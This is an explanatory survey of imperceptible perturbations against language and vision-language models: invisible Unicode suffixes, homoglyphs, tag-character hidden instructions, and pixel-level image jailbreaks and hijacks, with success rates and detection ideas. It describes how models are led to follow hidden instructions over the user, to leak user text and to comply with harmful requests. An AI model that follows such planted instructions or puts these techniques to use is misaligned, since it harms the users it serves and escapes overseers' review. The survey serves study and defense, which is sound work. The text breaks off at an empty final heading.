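# Imperceptible input perturbations against language models, and their detection by perplexity, length, attention and meaning

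## What makes a change to an input imperceptible

An imperceptible perturbation is a change to a machine-learning model's input that a person does not notice but that alters what the model receives. In text, an attacker can add Unicode characters that are normally invisible on screen, or swap a letter for a look-alike from another alphabet. In a photograph, an attacker can change pixel colours by amounts too small to notice. Researchers first studied such changes in image classifiers, but large language models are also vulnerable to them, through both text and images. The changes matter because people judge what a model will do with a message, web page or picture by looking at it themselves.

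### From stored characters to a model's output

A computer stores text as numbers. Unicode, the standard that covers nearly all writing systems, gives each character a number called a code point. The Latin letter "a" is U+0061, and the Cyrillic letter that looks like it is U+0430. UTF-8, the most common encoding, writes each code point as one to four bytes.

A person and a language model receive the same text in different forms. For the person, rendering software looks up a glyph, a drawn shape, for each code point in a font, and obeys control characters that set direction or spacing. For the model, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word may form a single token, while a rare character may be split into several byte-sized ones. In *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) looked up the tokens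 for Unicode's 256 variation selectors, invisible characters that normally choose between versions of a symbol, such as a plain and a coloured check mark. The tokenizers of GPT-4 and Llama 2 turn more than nine in ten of these selectors into four tokens each. Selectors placed after an ordinary letter do not change what appears on the screen.

The model computes its output from the tokens, without using how the text looks on screen. It replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions. For each token, the model computes a score s for that token and every earlier one, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of token j is exp(s_j) divided by the sum of exp(s_k) over all these tokens k. The model then combines information from the tokens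 in proportion to their weights. Every token adds a positive term to the sum, so even a meaningless token reduces the weights of the others. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again.

Images follow a similar path in a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. Each pixel holds three colour values, for red, green and blue, from 0 to 255. A component called the vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes an embedding for each. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) describes how another component in Qwen3-VL then merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring patches into one visual token. The visual tokens enter the language model in the same sequence as the text, and each one always comes from the same region of the image.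 Attention then processes visual and text tokens with the same arithmetic.

### Two readings of one input

A change to an input is imperceptible if the original and changed versions look the same to a person once software has rendered them, but reach the model as different encodings. The term describes a comparison between versions, so no character or pixel is imperceptible on its own. For text, *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) defines looking the same as either producing no visual change in a standards-compliant rendering engine, or differing so slightly that the average reader, using common fonts, misses it. Researchers separately measure whether the model's answer changes, using the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim.

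Boucher and colleagues sort such text changes into four kinds: invisible characters, homoglyphs (characters that look alike but have different codes), reorderings and deletions. A reordering uses the direction controls that exist for mixing Arabic or Hebrew with Latin script to display characters in a different order from the one in which they are stored. In a deletion, the stored text contains a character followed by a backspace, and neither appears on screen.

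Altered text can meet the strict half of the definition by rendering identically, pixel for pixel, but only in a given piece of software. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 Unicode control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file, and 130 left no visible trace in any of them. The paper does not describe even those 130 as invisible everywhere. In Arabic, for example, *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that a zero-width space leaves a word intact in some text-layout software but breaks the join between its letters in other software. The problem is smaller in everyday use. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that invisible characters and homoglyphs survived transmission as text messages and looked identical on Android and iOS phones.

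### What a limit such as 8/255 allows

Images rarely offer this exactness, because changing a pixel's value changes, however slightly, what the screen displays. Researchers instead cap the size of the change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that digital images often store each colour value in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels, so the smallest step is 1/255 of the range. A limit of 8/255 lets every colour value rise or fall by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Formally, the largest |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| over all colour values i must not exceed 8/255. The cap applies to each value separately, so an attacker may alter all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image at once.

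In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used a cap of this kind to define robustness formally. They chose it as a stand-in for perceptual similarity and left better notions of similarity to later research. Tests on people show that it is only a loose stand-in. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), participants called the original and the altered image different in 7% of pairs at a limit of 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people looked at single bird photographs and judged whether each had been altered. They did poorly at the smallest limits, but caught a majority of the altered photographs at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. Participants in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail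 Targeting* (2026) identified only 27.4% of altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different pictures and different methods of computing the change. The 330 participants had also first seen an example of a heavily altered image, which probably taught them what to look for. Still, the limit alone is not enough to establish that a change is imperceptible. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) shows a bobsled photograph in which a change within 16/255 erased the kerbs and added faint shapes to the white background. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, declines to call its own perturbations imperceptible even at 8/255. Most people will miss a change of 1/255 or 2/255. Whether they notice a change of 8/255 depends on the picture and how closely they look, and at 16/255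 a claim of imperceptibility needs separate evidence.

### Hidden messages and changes without a message

Some imperceptible changes spell out nothing, while others contain a hidden message, which is text in a code that a model can decode and follow. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, hid short instructions inside trivia questions by writing each letter in invisible characters. To comply, a model had to recover the letters and treat them as an instruction. Without hints or tools, the five models complied in at most 1.1% of cases. With a tool for running code and an explanation of the encoding, the most susceptible models complied almost every time.

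The invisible suffix of Gao and colleagues consists of hundreds of variation selectors that do not decode to any message, because an automated search selected them only for their effect on the model's output probabilities. Many small pixel changes also carry no message. For example, one can lead a model to describe a cat where a person sees a dog, though the picture contains no words. Once someone has decoded a hidden message, a moderator or another model can judge it like any other sentence, but a perturbation without a message can be detected only from its traces in the encoding and in the model's computation.

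Attackers use both kinds mainly for jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safety training should make it refuse, such as instructions for a crime. Its author is usually the user, who knows exactly what the input contains, so invisibility only helps against moderators and others who review the text. A prompt injection places instructions in content that the model processes, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of the user's. Invisibility hides these instructions from the user, who asks for a summary of a page and sees only its visible part.

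### Hard cases

A homoglyph qualifies as imperceptible when the reader's font draws both characters alike, but fonts often draw them differently. Nemecek and colleagues compared 21 pairs of letters that share a name across the Latin, Cyrillic and Greek alphabets. In the three fonts that contain all of them, only 19% to 52% of the pairs were identical. A pair with a slight difference can still qualify under the looser half of the definition if readers overlook it. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) includes a supposed look-alike for the digit 7 that does not qualify, because it looks quite unlike a 7. The same paper notes that popular models often, but not always, recognise a homoglyph and restore the intended character. A swap that the model corrects is still an imperceptible perturbation, even though it fails.

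White text on a white background consists of ordinary characters hidden by formatting. It counts as imperceptible whenever the model receives text extracted from the page, because the model gets words where a person sees a blank area. If the model receives a screenshot instead, text that exactly matches the background leaves no trace in the pixels, so the model receives nothing extra. Text that differs from the background by a shade or two becomes a small pixel change that carries a message.

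An altered font can make a person and a model read different text on the same page. Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, built a web page whose custom font draws stored gibberish as readable instructions, while the page shrinks its harmless stored text to one pixel in the background colour. An assistant that processes the page's code receives video-game fan fiction, but the visitor reads steps that would give an attacker control of the computer. The altered font meets the definition even though no one altered an innocent original, because an honest page displaying the same instructions in a normal font would look the same but be encoded differently. Unusually, the attack misinforms the model in order to harm the person.

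The better-known, visible form of the adversarial suffix is a string of word fragments and stray symbols, found by automated search, that an attacker adds to a request. Any attentive reader would notice it, so it is not imperceptible. Its mechanism is still the closest to that of the invisible suffix, since neither carries a message.

Fluent jailbreaks present a harmful request in ordinary readable language, for example as part of a persuasive story. They are not imperceptible in the narrow sense, because a person and the model read the same sentences. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), a study of Tibetan script, uses a broader definition, under which a perturbation is imperceptible if the text stays close to the original in appearance or in meaning. A good paraphrase would meet that definition. The narrower definition is more useful for detection, because a reviewer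 can read all of a paraphrase but cannot see hidden characters. Fluent jailbreaks are still an important comparison, since a detector of odd encodings would miss them.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A detector gives each input a score that should be higher for attacks than for harmless inputs, and flags every input whose score reaches a threshold. The score might be the text's perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts the text), its length, or some measure of attention or meaning. Suppose five harmless inputs score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and four attacks score 4, 6, 7 and 9. With a threshold of 6, the detector catches three of the four attacks, a detection rate of 75%. It also flags the harmless input that scored 8, for a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 9 removes the false positive, but the detector then catches only one attack.

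AUROC measures how well the score separates attacks from harmless inputs without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The attack with score 4 outscores three harmless inputs, those with 6 and 7 outscore four each, and the one with 9 outscores all five. The attack scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

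A detector with a good AUROC can still be useless as an alarm, because attacks are usually rare. If a service handles a million harmless messages and 100 attacks a day, a detector that catches 95% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1% would raise 95 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones.

The false positive rate also depends on which harmless text the designers used to set the threshold. Nemecek and colleagues built a detector for watermarks (hidden marks of origin) made of homoglyphs and invisible characters. They set the threshold at the score that only 1% of unmarked samples exceeded. In new tests the false positive rate averaged 1.01%, but it reached 5.0% for one combination of language, text length and processing, because each threshold and each rate was estimated from only 400 to 1,000 trials. Ordinary spelling can cause larger errors. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner in many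 prefixes, suffixes and compound words, Khmer marks word breaks with zero-width spaces, and 22 of the 40 language varieties in the study already contained some of the invisible characters that the watermark inserts. A detector that treats every invisible character as an attack may therefore work well on English but flag a large share of harmless Persian text.

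## How invisible characters change what a language model computes

An invisible character inside a word splits the word into pieces that are rare in the model's training data. Large numbers of invisible characters compete with the visible text for the model's attention. If the characters encode a message, the model may decode it and follow it. Researchers have measured these effects mostly on different models, and the size of the damage varies enormously.

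### Early tests on translation and moderation

Criminals used invisible characters before machine-learning researchers studied them. In late 2018 the security company Avanan discovered phishing messages with zero-width characters inside malicious web addresses. The characters kept Microsoft's Office 365 filters from recognising the links. *Fall of Giants* (2021), which recounts the case, tested the same technique on commercial text-analysis services and listed 24 characters that could be used this way.

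Boucher and colleagues ran a much broader test within months. They applied invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions to the inputs of five open-source and three commercial models. The models translated text, recognised toxic comments, judged whether one sentence follows from another, found names or classified emotions. The attacker could see each model's outputs but not its internals, and could make up to five changes to a text. A single change often reduced performance significantly, and three were enough to break most of the models. With five changes, an attacker could make the sentence-comparison model give a chosen answer up to 80% of the time. Without any changes the figure would be about 33%, because one of the three possible answers is already the right one.

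Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's toxicity classifier, the name-finding model or the emotion classifier, although the other kinds of change degraded the toxicity classifier by up to 75%. Boucher and colleagues suspected that these models' tokenizers ignore the invisible characters chosen for the experiments. If so, an invisible character can affect a model only if the tokenizer passes it on.

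Many language systems of that time had a fixed vocabulary and replaced everything outside it with a single "unknown" token. An invisible character between two words became an unknown token between two normal ones. Inside a word, it could also split the word into shorter pieces. A homoglyph became either a rare token or an unknown one. With deletions and reorderings, the model received all the stored characters in their stored order. Later, *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) tested the same four kinds of change on GPT models that read source code, and *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* tested invisible characters and homoglyphs on spam filters.

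### Words cut into unfamiliar pieces

A tokenizer maps a common word to a single token only when the word's letters are adjacent. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted a variation selector after every character of school maths problems and programming tasks. The model then received "the" as t, selector, h, selector, e, selector instead of its usual single token.

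Inserting an invisible character into a word can be worse than deleting the word. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) studied ordinary noise such as typos and dropped words. Dropping a word leaves its neighbours' tokens unchanged, but editing one character makes the tokenizer split the surrounding word again, which disturbs the token sequence far more. Very different models lost accuracy at nearly the same rate when words were dropped, but their results diverged when single characters were changed. A result for one model is therefore a poor guide to how another will handle invisible characters.

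Zhuo and colleagues also measured the effect of splitting alone by giving models the maths problems one character per token, with nothing added. Large models can evidently still read text split this way. Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model with 32 billion parameters, fell from 95.6% to 93.0% correct, and Llama 3.1 70B fell from 93.6% to 88.3%. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

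Adding the selectors did far more harm. When Qwen3-30B was set to reason before answering, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one selector after each character, 7.0% with two and 2.2% with three. Llama 3.1 70B fell to 10.0% with one selector per character. DeepSeek-Reasoner held up better, solving 88.5% of the problems with one selector and 70.6% with three, compared with 94.4% on clean text. The revised version of the study, *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, reports similar resilience when the letters within nearly every word are shuffled.

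Some of these models recover the text by writing it out. Qwen3-30B, without its reasoning mode, began about two thirds of its answers by restating the problem in clean words, sometimes with errors. Llama 3.1 70B did so in only 5% of its answers, but one worked example of restating a problem raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 50.8%, so it had the ability but seldom used it unprompted. Qwen3-30B's restatements came out in ordinary whole-word tokens, not letter by letter, so Zhuo and colleagues think the model works out the meaning in its layers before writing it out, instead of following a rule for skipping selectors.

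A visible letter can reduce accuracy more than an invisible character. When the researchers inserted the letter "A" after each character instead of a selector, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 3.2%. The tokenizer had merged many of the added letters with their neighbours into tokens from other words. Accuracy was lower with one "A" than with two, but not when the researchers forced every character into its own token. Misleading word fragments apparently disrupt the model more than separate noise tokens do.

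Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, found that character edits generally did more damage to a much smaller model when they added more tokens. The model, Laya (421 million parameters), doesn't write text but chooses among named options, for example to sort customer messages. The researchers fine-tuned a version of it and measured what share of its correct answers each edit turned wrong. A zero-width space after every character turned 72% of them wrong, while a right-to-left override, which barely changes the text's tokens, turned 2.6% wrong. Across 16 kinds of character edit, the rank correlation between growth in token count and damage was 0.96, where 1 would be complete agreement.

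That correlation does not prove that length itself causes the harm. Some of the 16 edits, such as full-width letters, are visible. Laya also accepts only 512 tokens, so long texts may have been truncated. Zhuo and colleagues found a large effect even with the number of added characters held constant. Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of the problems when they inserted the same selector every time, but only 2.2% when they drew from all 256. A model can learn to disregard a repeated pattern more easily than a varied one.

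Training on noisy text helped Laya surprisingly little. Khan and P fine-tuned one version on typos, look-alike letters and zero-width spaces, and its losses to unfamiliar Unicode tricks shrank by only 3.7 percentage points. By contrast, training another version on visible injected commands cut the success rate of newly worded ones by 30 points. The tokenizer's preprocessing may matter more. *TokSuite* (2025) compared models with different tokenizers on questions written in decorative, full-width and similar letters. Most lost around 60% of their accuracy, including the byte-level ByT5. XGLM, whose tokenizer first converts such letters to plain ones, lost 9%. But this standard conversion does not remove zero-width spaces or variation selectors.

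### Three thousand tokens that nobody sees

Most current language models no longer have an unknown token for rare characters. Their tokenizers fall back on bytes, and every possible byte has a token. A variation selector takes three or four bytes in UTF-8. In the counts that Gao and colleagues give for Llama 2, 240 of the 256 selectors become four tokens each, 15 become three and one has a token of its own. The average is

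(240 × 4 + 15 × 3 + 1 × 1) / 256 = 1,006 / 256 ≈ 3.93 tokens.

For most models, Gao and colleagues attached invisible suffixes of 800 selectors to harmful questions. If the selectors are drawn evenly, they average 3.93 tokens each, so a suffix is about 3,100 tokens long. Llama 3.1 uses three tokens instead of four for most selectors, but its suffixes contained 1,200 selectors, or about 3,400 tokens.

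The attention formula gives a rough estimate of how much a long invisible suffix can reduce the attention a question receives. Suppose the question has 20 tokens, the suffix has 3,144, and the model gives every token the same score. The question then receives 20/3,164 of the attention, or about 0.6%. To receive half, each question token would need a score about 5.1 higher than the suffix tokens' score, which is the natural logarithm of 3,144/20. This calculation is only a starting point, because training teaches a model to score relevant tokens higher.

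Models can resist some of this dilution. Each layer of a language model contains many attention heads, and each head computes its own set of weights. Zhuo and colleagues measured attention in Qwen3-14B on text with three selectors after each character and found that some heads attended mostly to the visible characters. This filtering has limits. On clean text, adding irrelevant background to the maths problems lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy by less than one percentage point. With one selector after each character, the longest background lowered it from 43.4% to 5.2%.

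### Random and tuned suffixes

A suffix comes after the question and leaves its words intact, so it can affect the answer only through its own tokens. Gao and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 50 harmful questions from AdvBench, a common test set. For each question they compared the plain text, a suffix of randomly chosen selectors, and a suffix tuned to make the model begin its answer with a compliant word such as "Sure". A model from the GPT-4 family graded the answers from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful jailbreak.

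| Model | No suffix | Random suffix | Tuned suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 28% | 100% |

The random suffixes test whether any large number of invisible tokens would have the same effect. They raised the success rate by 16 percentage points (8 of the 50 questions) on Vicuna and Mistral, by one question on Llama 2, and not at all on Llama 3.1. The tuned suffixes succeeded 72 to 96 points more often than the random ones, so most of the effect comes from which selectors the suffix contains and their order. Dilution of attention cannot be the whole explanation, because random selectors dilute attention too.

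Gao and colleagues let each model answer repeatedly, with random variation between attempts, so the success rate for a single attempt would be lower than the table shows. The attack usually succeeded within three attempts on Vicuna, typically needed up to ten on Llama 2 and Mistral, and needed more on Llama 3.1. All four models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the experiment does not show that an invisible suffix would work against a large current model.

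The same researchers also tested a prompt injection. The user asked for the sentiment of a film review, but the review was followed by an instruction to label a message as spam or not spam instead. With a tuned suffix of 400 selectors, all four models carried out the injected task in all 50 cases. Random suffixes achieved this in 56% of cases on Vicuna and 38% on Mistral, but never on the two Llama models. In the published example, however, the injected instruction is in plain English, so a user who read the whole input would see it. The invisible suffix only makes the model more likely to follow that instruction.

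### What the attention and embedding analyses establish

Gao and colleagues used contrastive input erasure to find out how the suffix works. This method removes one token from the input and measures how the model's preference between two possible next words changes, here "Sure" and "Sorry". If removing a token makes "Sorry" less likely relative to "Sure", that token had been encouraging a refusal. In the one example they present, a question about hacking, the words that name the hacking have the most influence without the suffix, and they favour refusal. With the suffix, all words of the question have little influence, and the suffix tokens have more.

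Gao and colleagues describe this as a shift of attention, but the method measures influence on the answer, not attention weights. A token may receive a large attention weight and still barely affect the next word. Showing that an attention-based detector works would therefore require separate evidence, since such a detector relies on the weights themselves.

One example shows that influence can move from the question to the suffix, but not how often this happens across the 50 questions. It also does not show that the shift causes the jailbreak, because the same shift might occur with any long suffix. A comparison with random suffixes that failed would help. If influence moved to those as well, the shift would not explain why the tuned ones succeed.

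The second analysis covers more prompts but provides weaker evidence. Gao and colleagues took embeddings of the original questions and of the versions with tuned suffixes, and plotted them with t-SNE, a method that draws long lists of numbers as points on a flat map and is designed to keep similar ones close together. The two groups formed clearly separate clusters. Some separation was almost certain, because these embeddings come from the model's first step, before attention combines any tokens. The question has the same embeddings in both versions, so the difference comes from the thousands of extra tokens. Random suffixes would probably form a separate cluster too, although they rarely stop the model from refusing. The plot confirms that the model receives a very different input, but not why it stops refusing. Other kinds of evidence are needed to test possible reasons, such as tokens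 that were rare in training or safety training that affects only the first words of an answer.

### Hidden text that a model can decode

Splitting rare characters into bytes also preserves the differences between them, which are lost when a tokenizer replaces them all with the same unknown token. Invisible characters can therefore carry a message into the model.

Tag characters are especially convenient for this. They duplicate the printable characters of ASCII (the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation) in a range that virtually no font draws, as *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) explains. Security researchers have documented since 2024 that several leading models follow instructions written in tag characters. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compared eight ways of planting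 instructions in the descriptions of software tools a model can use. People approve these descriptions before the model receives them, and only the instructions in tag characters escaped their review.

Graves's trivia experiment measured how readily models follow such hidden messages. Each of the 30 questions contained a hidden instruction to give a particular wrong answer, and a model counted as complying if it gave that answer and not the right one. One encoding replaced each character of the instruction with a tag character. The other used two zero-width characters as the digits 0 and 1, with eight digits per character, so a 12-character instruction became 96 invisible characters. Some prompts gave no hint of the message, some named the invisible characters, and others included the full decoding rules. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI produced 8,308 outputs, some with a tool for running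 Python code and some without.

| Model | Complied without code tool | Complied with code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

The tool makes such a difference because it turns decoding into simple arithmetic. The model can write a short program that converts the code points back into letters and returns the message as ordinary text. Without the tool, the model has to recover each letter from unusual tokens within its own layers.

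These percentages combine prompts with and without hints, and three quarters of the prompts that carried a message also contained a hint. The high rates depended on the hints. With the tool alone, the models complied in 0% to 11% of cases, compared with at most 1.1% with neither aid. With both, the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding reached 98% to 100%. The high rates therefore measure how well a model can decode a message once it is told to look for one. The danger from a web page or email whose author controls nothing else is closer to the low rates, since that author cannot add a hint to the model's instructions, and a visible hint on the page might reveal the attack. Graves points out that an attacker who also writes a tool's description could put the hint there.

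The most effective encoding for an attacker depended on which company made the model. With the tool and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width messages but almost none of those in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed every message in tag characters and between 48% and 68% of the zero-width ones. Graves suspects that differences in the tokenizers or the training data explain this, but did not inspect either.

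A model that decodes a hidden message may still not follow it. Graves worded some messages as plain requests and others as commands to ignore all previous instructions. The commands reduced compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% for Claude Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, probably because these models had learned to resist such phrases. The commands increased compliance from 43.7% to 59.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.

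Graves sent the prompts through the companies' APIs, and chat products may treat the same text differently. The security company FireTail tested several such products in September 2025, according to trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter*. Some products removed tag characters before the text reached the model, while others passed them on.

### Newer models

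Since these experiments, Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models that on the whole resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that in a general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 5.5% of cases and against its successor, Opus 5, in 2.0%. They succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0% of cases, only slightly below the 20.8% for the older GPT-5.5, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

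These rates are for prompt injection in general, and improvements may not carry over to invisible characters. A model that ignores instructions in a web page should also ignore those it decodes from hidden characters. But newer models are better at writing code and more often have the tools to run it, so they are more able to find a hidden message. Graves's results are a reason to repeat the experiment on newer models with a code tool and no hints, the setup closest to an assistant that browses the web by itself.

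## How small pixel changes steer models that read images

Researchers have combined many small pixel changes to make open vision-language models obey harmful requests, repeat chosen sentences or describe a different picture. These attacks usually require access to the model's internals. Without it, an attacker has to prepare the image on other models and hope it also works on the target. Images altered to change a model's description often work on commercial models too, but images altered to jailbreak a model rarely work even on other open models.

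### How a picture joins the text

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that many open vision-language models share. Developers start with a pretrained language model and a pretrained vision encoder, often CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. The language model can't use the encoder's embeddings directly, so the developers train a projector to convert them before they join the user's words in the input. In LLaVA, an open model from 2023, the projector is a single linear layer.

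A text token's embedding comes from a fixed table with one row per token, so text can give the language model only as many different embeddings as its vocabulary has entries. The projector has no such table for images, so it can output embeddings that lie between those of words or far from all of them. An attacker who controls the picture can therefore give the language model inputs that no typed sentence would produce.

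### Why pixels are easier to adjust than words

To choose a useful change, an attacker needs to know how each colour value in the image affects the model's answer. A single backward pass through the model computes a slope for every colour value, which shows how much more or less likely a chosen answer becomes if that value rises slightly. The attacker can then adjust all the values at once. Stored colour values change in steps, but the steps are small enough to treat the values as continuous.

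Tokens can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can, because no token lies halfway between "cat" and "car". A slope may show which way to move an embedding, but the attacker has to switch to another existing token, which may be so far away that the slope no longer applies. Text attacks therefore have to try many candidate tokens.

Images also give an attacker far more options than text. In the open model MiniGPT-4, a 224-by-224 image takes up 32 positions in the sequence. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* that the image's pixels allow 256^150,528 pictures, or about 10^362,507. By comparison, 32 words from a dictionary of 10,000 allow 10^128 combinations. If each colour value can change by at most 8/255, it still has up to 17 settings, which allows about 10^185,000 pictures. Qi and colleagues also gave a text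 attack the same goal and 32 freely chosen tokens. It took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack and came less close to the goal than a picture with a limit of 16/255.

The failure of weak text attacks does not prove that models are safe against text. Carlini and colleagues tried huge numbers of strings to build test problems for GPT-2 that they knew had solutions. The better of two existing text attacks solved 11% of these problems, and 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens, so the attacks missed solutions that existed. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better methods would succeed, and the automated search behind adversarial suffixes appeared soon afterwards.

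### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain with a simple linear model why changes too small to see can have a large effect. The model multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. If an attacker adds a change η to the input, the score becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

Suppose that no value may change by more than ε. The attacker raises the score most by adding ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every value with a negative weight, so that ηᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ). Each product wᵢηᵢ is then ε|wᵢ|, which is never negative, so the products don't cancel each other. With n values and an average weight size of m, the score rises by εmn. The effect therefore grows in proportion to the number of values in the image, even though ε stays the same.

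For a 224-by-224 colour image, a limit of 8/255 and an average weight size of 0.001, the shift is

150,528 × 8/255 × 0.001 ≈ 4.7.

If the signs are random instead, most of the effects cancel. The expected shift is zero, and its typical size grows only with the square root of n. With weights of equal size, that gives

√150,528 × 8/255 × 0.001 ≈ 0.012.

Suppose the score is the log-odds that a picture shows a cat, and the model starts at a probability of 1%. The aligned changes raise the probability to 53%, while random changes of the same size typically move it by about 0.01 percentage points. This is why a model can cope with ordinary camera noise but fail on a deliberately chosen change that is no larger.

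For logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, the sign rule gives exactly the most damaging change. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the rule raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the full brightness range, which is easy to see but leaves the digits readable. They also trained deeper networks on digits with random noise, but these still misclassified 86% to 90% of digits altered by the sign rule, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise. This fits the calculation, since random noise almost never resembles the aligned change.

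### Where the linear picture stops being accurate

A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel. Its slopes at the original image can stand in for the weights, but they change as the image changes. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means that their slopes stay constant within a small region of possible inputs and change from one region to the next. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the straight line from an original image to its altered version crosses many such regions, and that lines in the direction of the sign rule tended to cross more of them than lines in random directions. The paper concludes that this contradicts the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

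The finding rules out using εmn to predict the exact shift in a deep network. It does less damage to the central idea that small effects add up, because slopes can differ from region to region and still mostly agree in sign. Attackers also allow for the bends by taking many small steps and recomputing the slopes at each one.

The linear argument covers one score, but a language model's answer consists of many tokens. An attacker may need to control only the opening tokens. Carlini and colleagues found that a model that has begun a harmful reply tends to continue it without further influence.

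### Image jailbreaks and hijacks in 2023

Qi and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda to make MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. They then paired the picture with 40 harmful requests, collected ten answers to each and judged them by hand. Compared with the unaltered panda, changing pixel values by up to 16/255 raised compliance from 26% to 62% for attacks on social groups, from 49% to 59% for disinformation, from 50% to 80% for violence and crime, and from 20% to 50% for hostility towards humanity. The 66 sentences insulted people but gave no instructions for crimes, so the picture had weakened the model's refusals more generally.

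The effect also appeared in two other models, in a test where they continued provocative texts. With the strongest altered picture for each model, the share of toxic continuations rose from 34% to 61% for InstructBLIP and from 9% to 52% for a version of LLaVA based on Llama 2.

Carlini and colleagues reached a 100% success rate on three open models, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter. Their test was easier to pass because it only required the answer to contain a chosen toxic phrase. They set no tight limit on pixel changes and measured the total size of the change afterwards. Attacking LLaVA took by far the smallest change, less than a quarter of the size needed for LLaMA Adapter. But the starting images were random noise, so these measurements give little indication of what a person would notice in a photograph.

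In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) provide the clearest evidence of how success depends on the pixel limit. They attacked a LLaVA model built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, using four kinds of trained image. The first made the model answer every request with one exact sentence containing a link. The second made it copy the user's text into a command that would email it to the attacker. The third jailbroke the model, and the fourth made it answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. All tests used requests that had not been used to train the images.

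| Pixel limit | Exact sentence | Leak of user's text | Jailbreak | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 1/255 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |

Three of the four attacks almost always failed at 2/255 but usually succeeded at 4/255. The hijacks therefore worked only at limits where some people notice the change. The failures at 2/255 don't prove safety at that limit, because a different search might find an image that works.

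Bailey and colleagues also compared the images with an adversarial suffix of 32 tokens. The suffix jailbroke the model in 82% of cases, fairly close to the images' rate, but it produced the exact sentence in only 13.5% and never leaked the user's text correctly. A jailbreak only has to make the model comply instead of refusing, and many different answers count as success. The other two attacks require control over nearly every token, and the continuous image input has a much larger advantage there.

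### Why image jailbreaks rarely transfer

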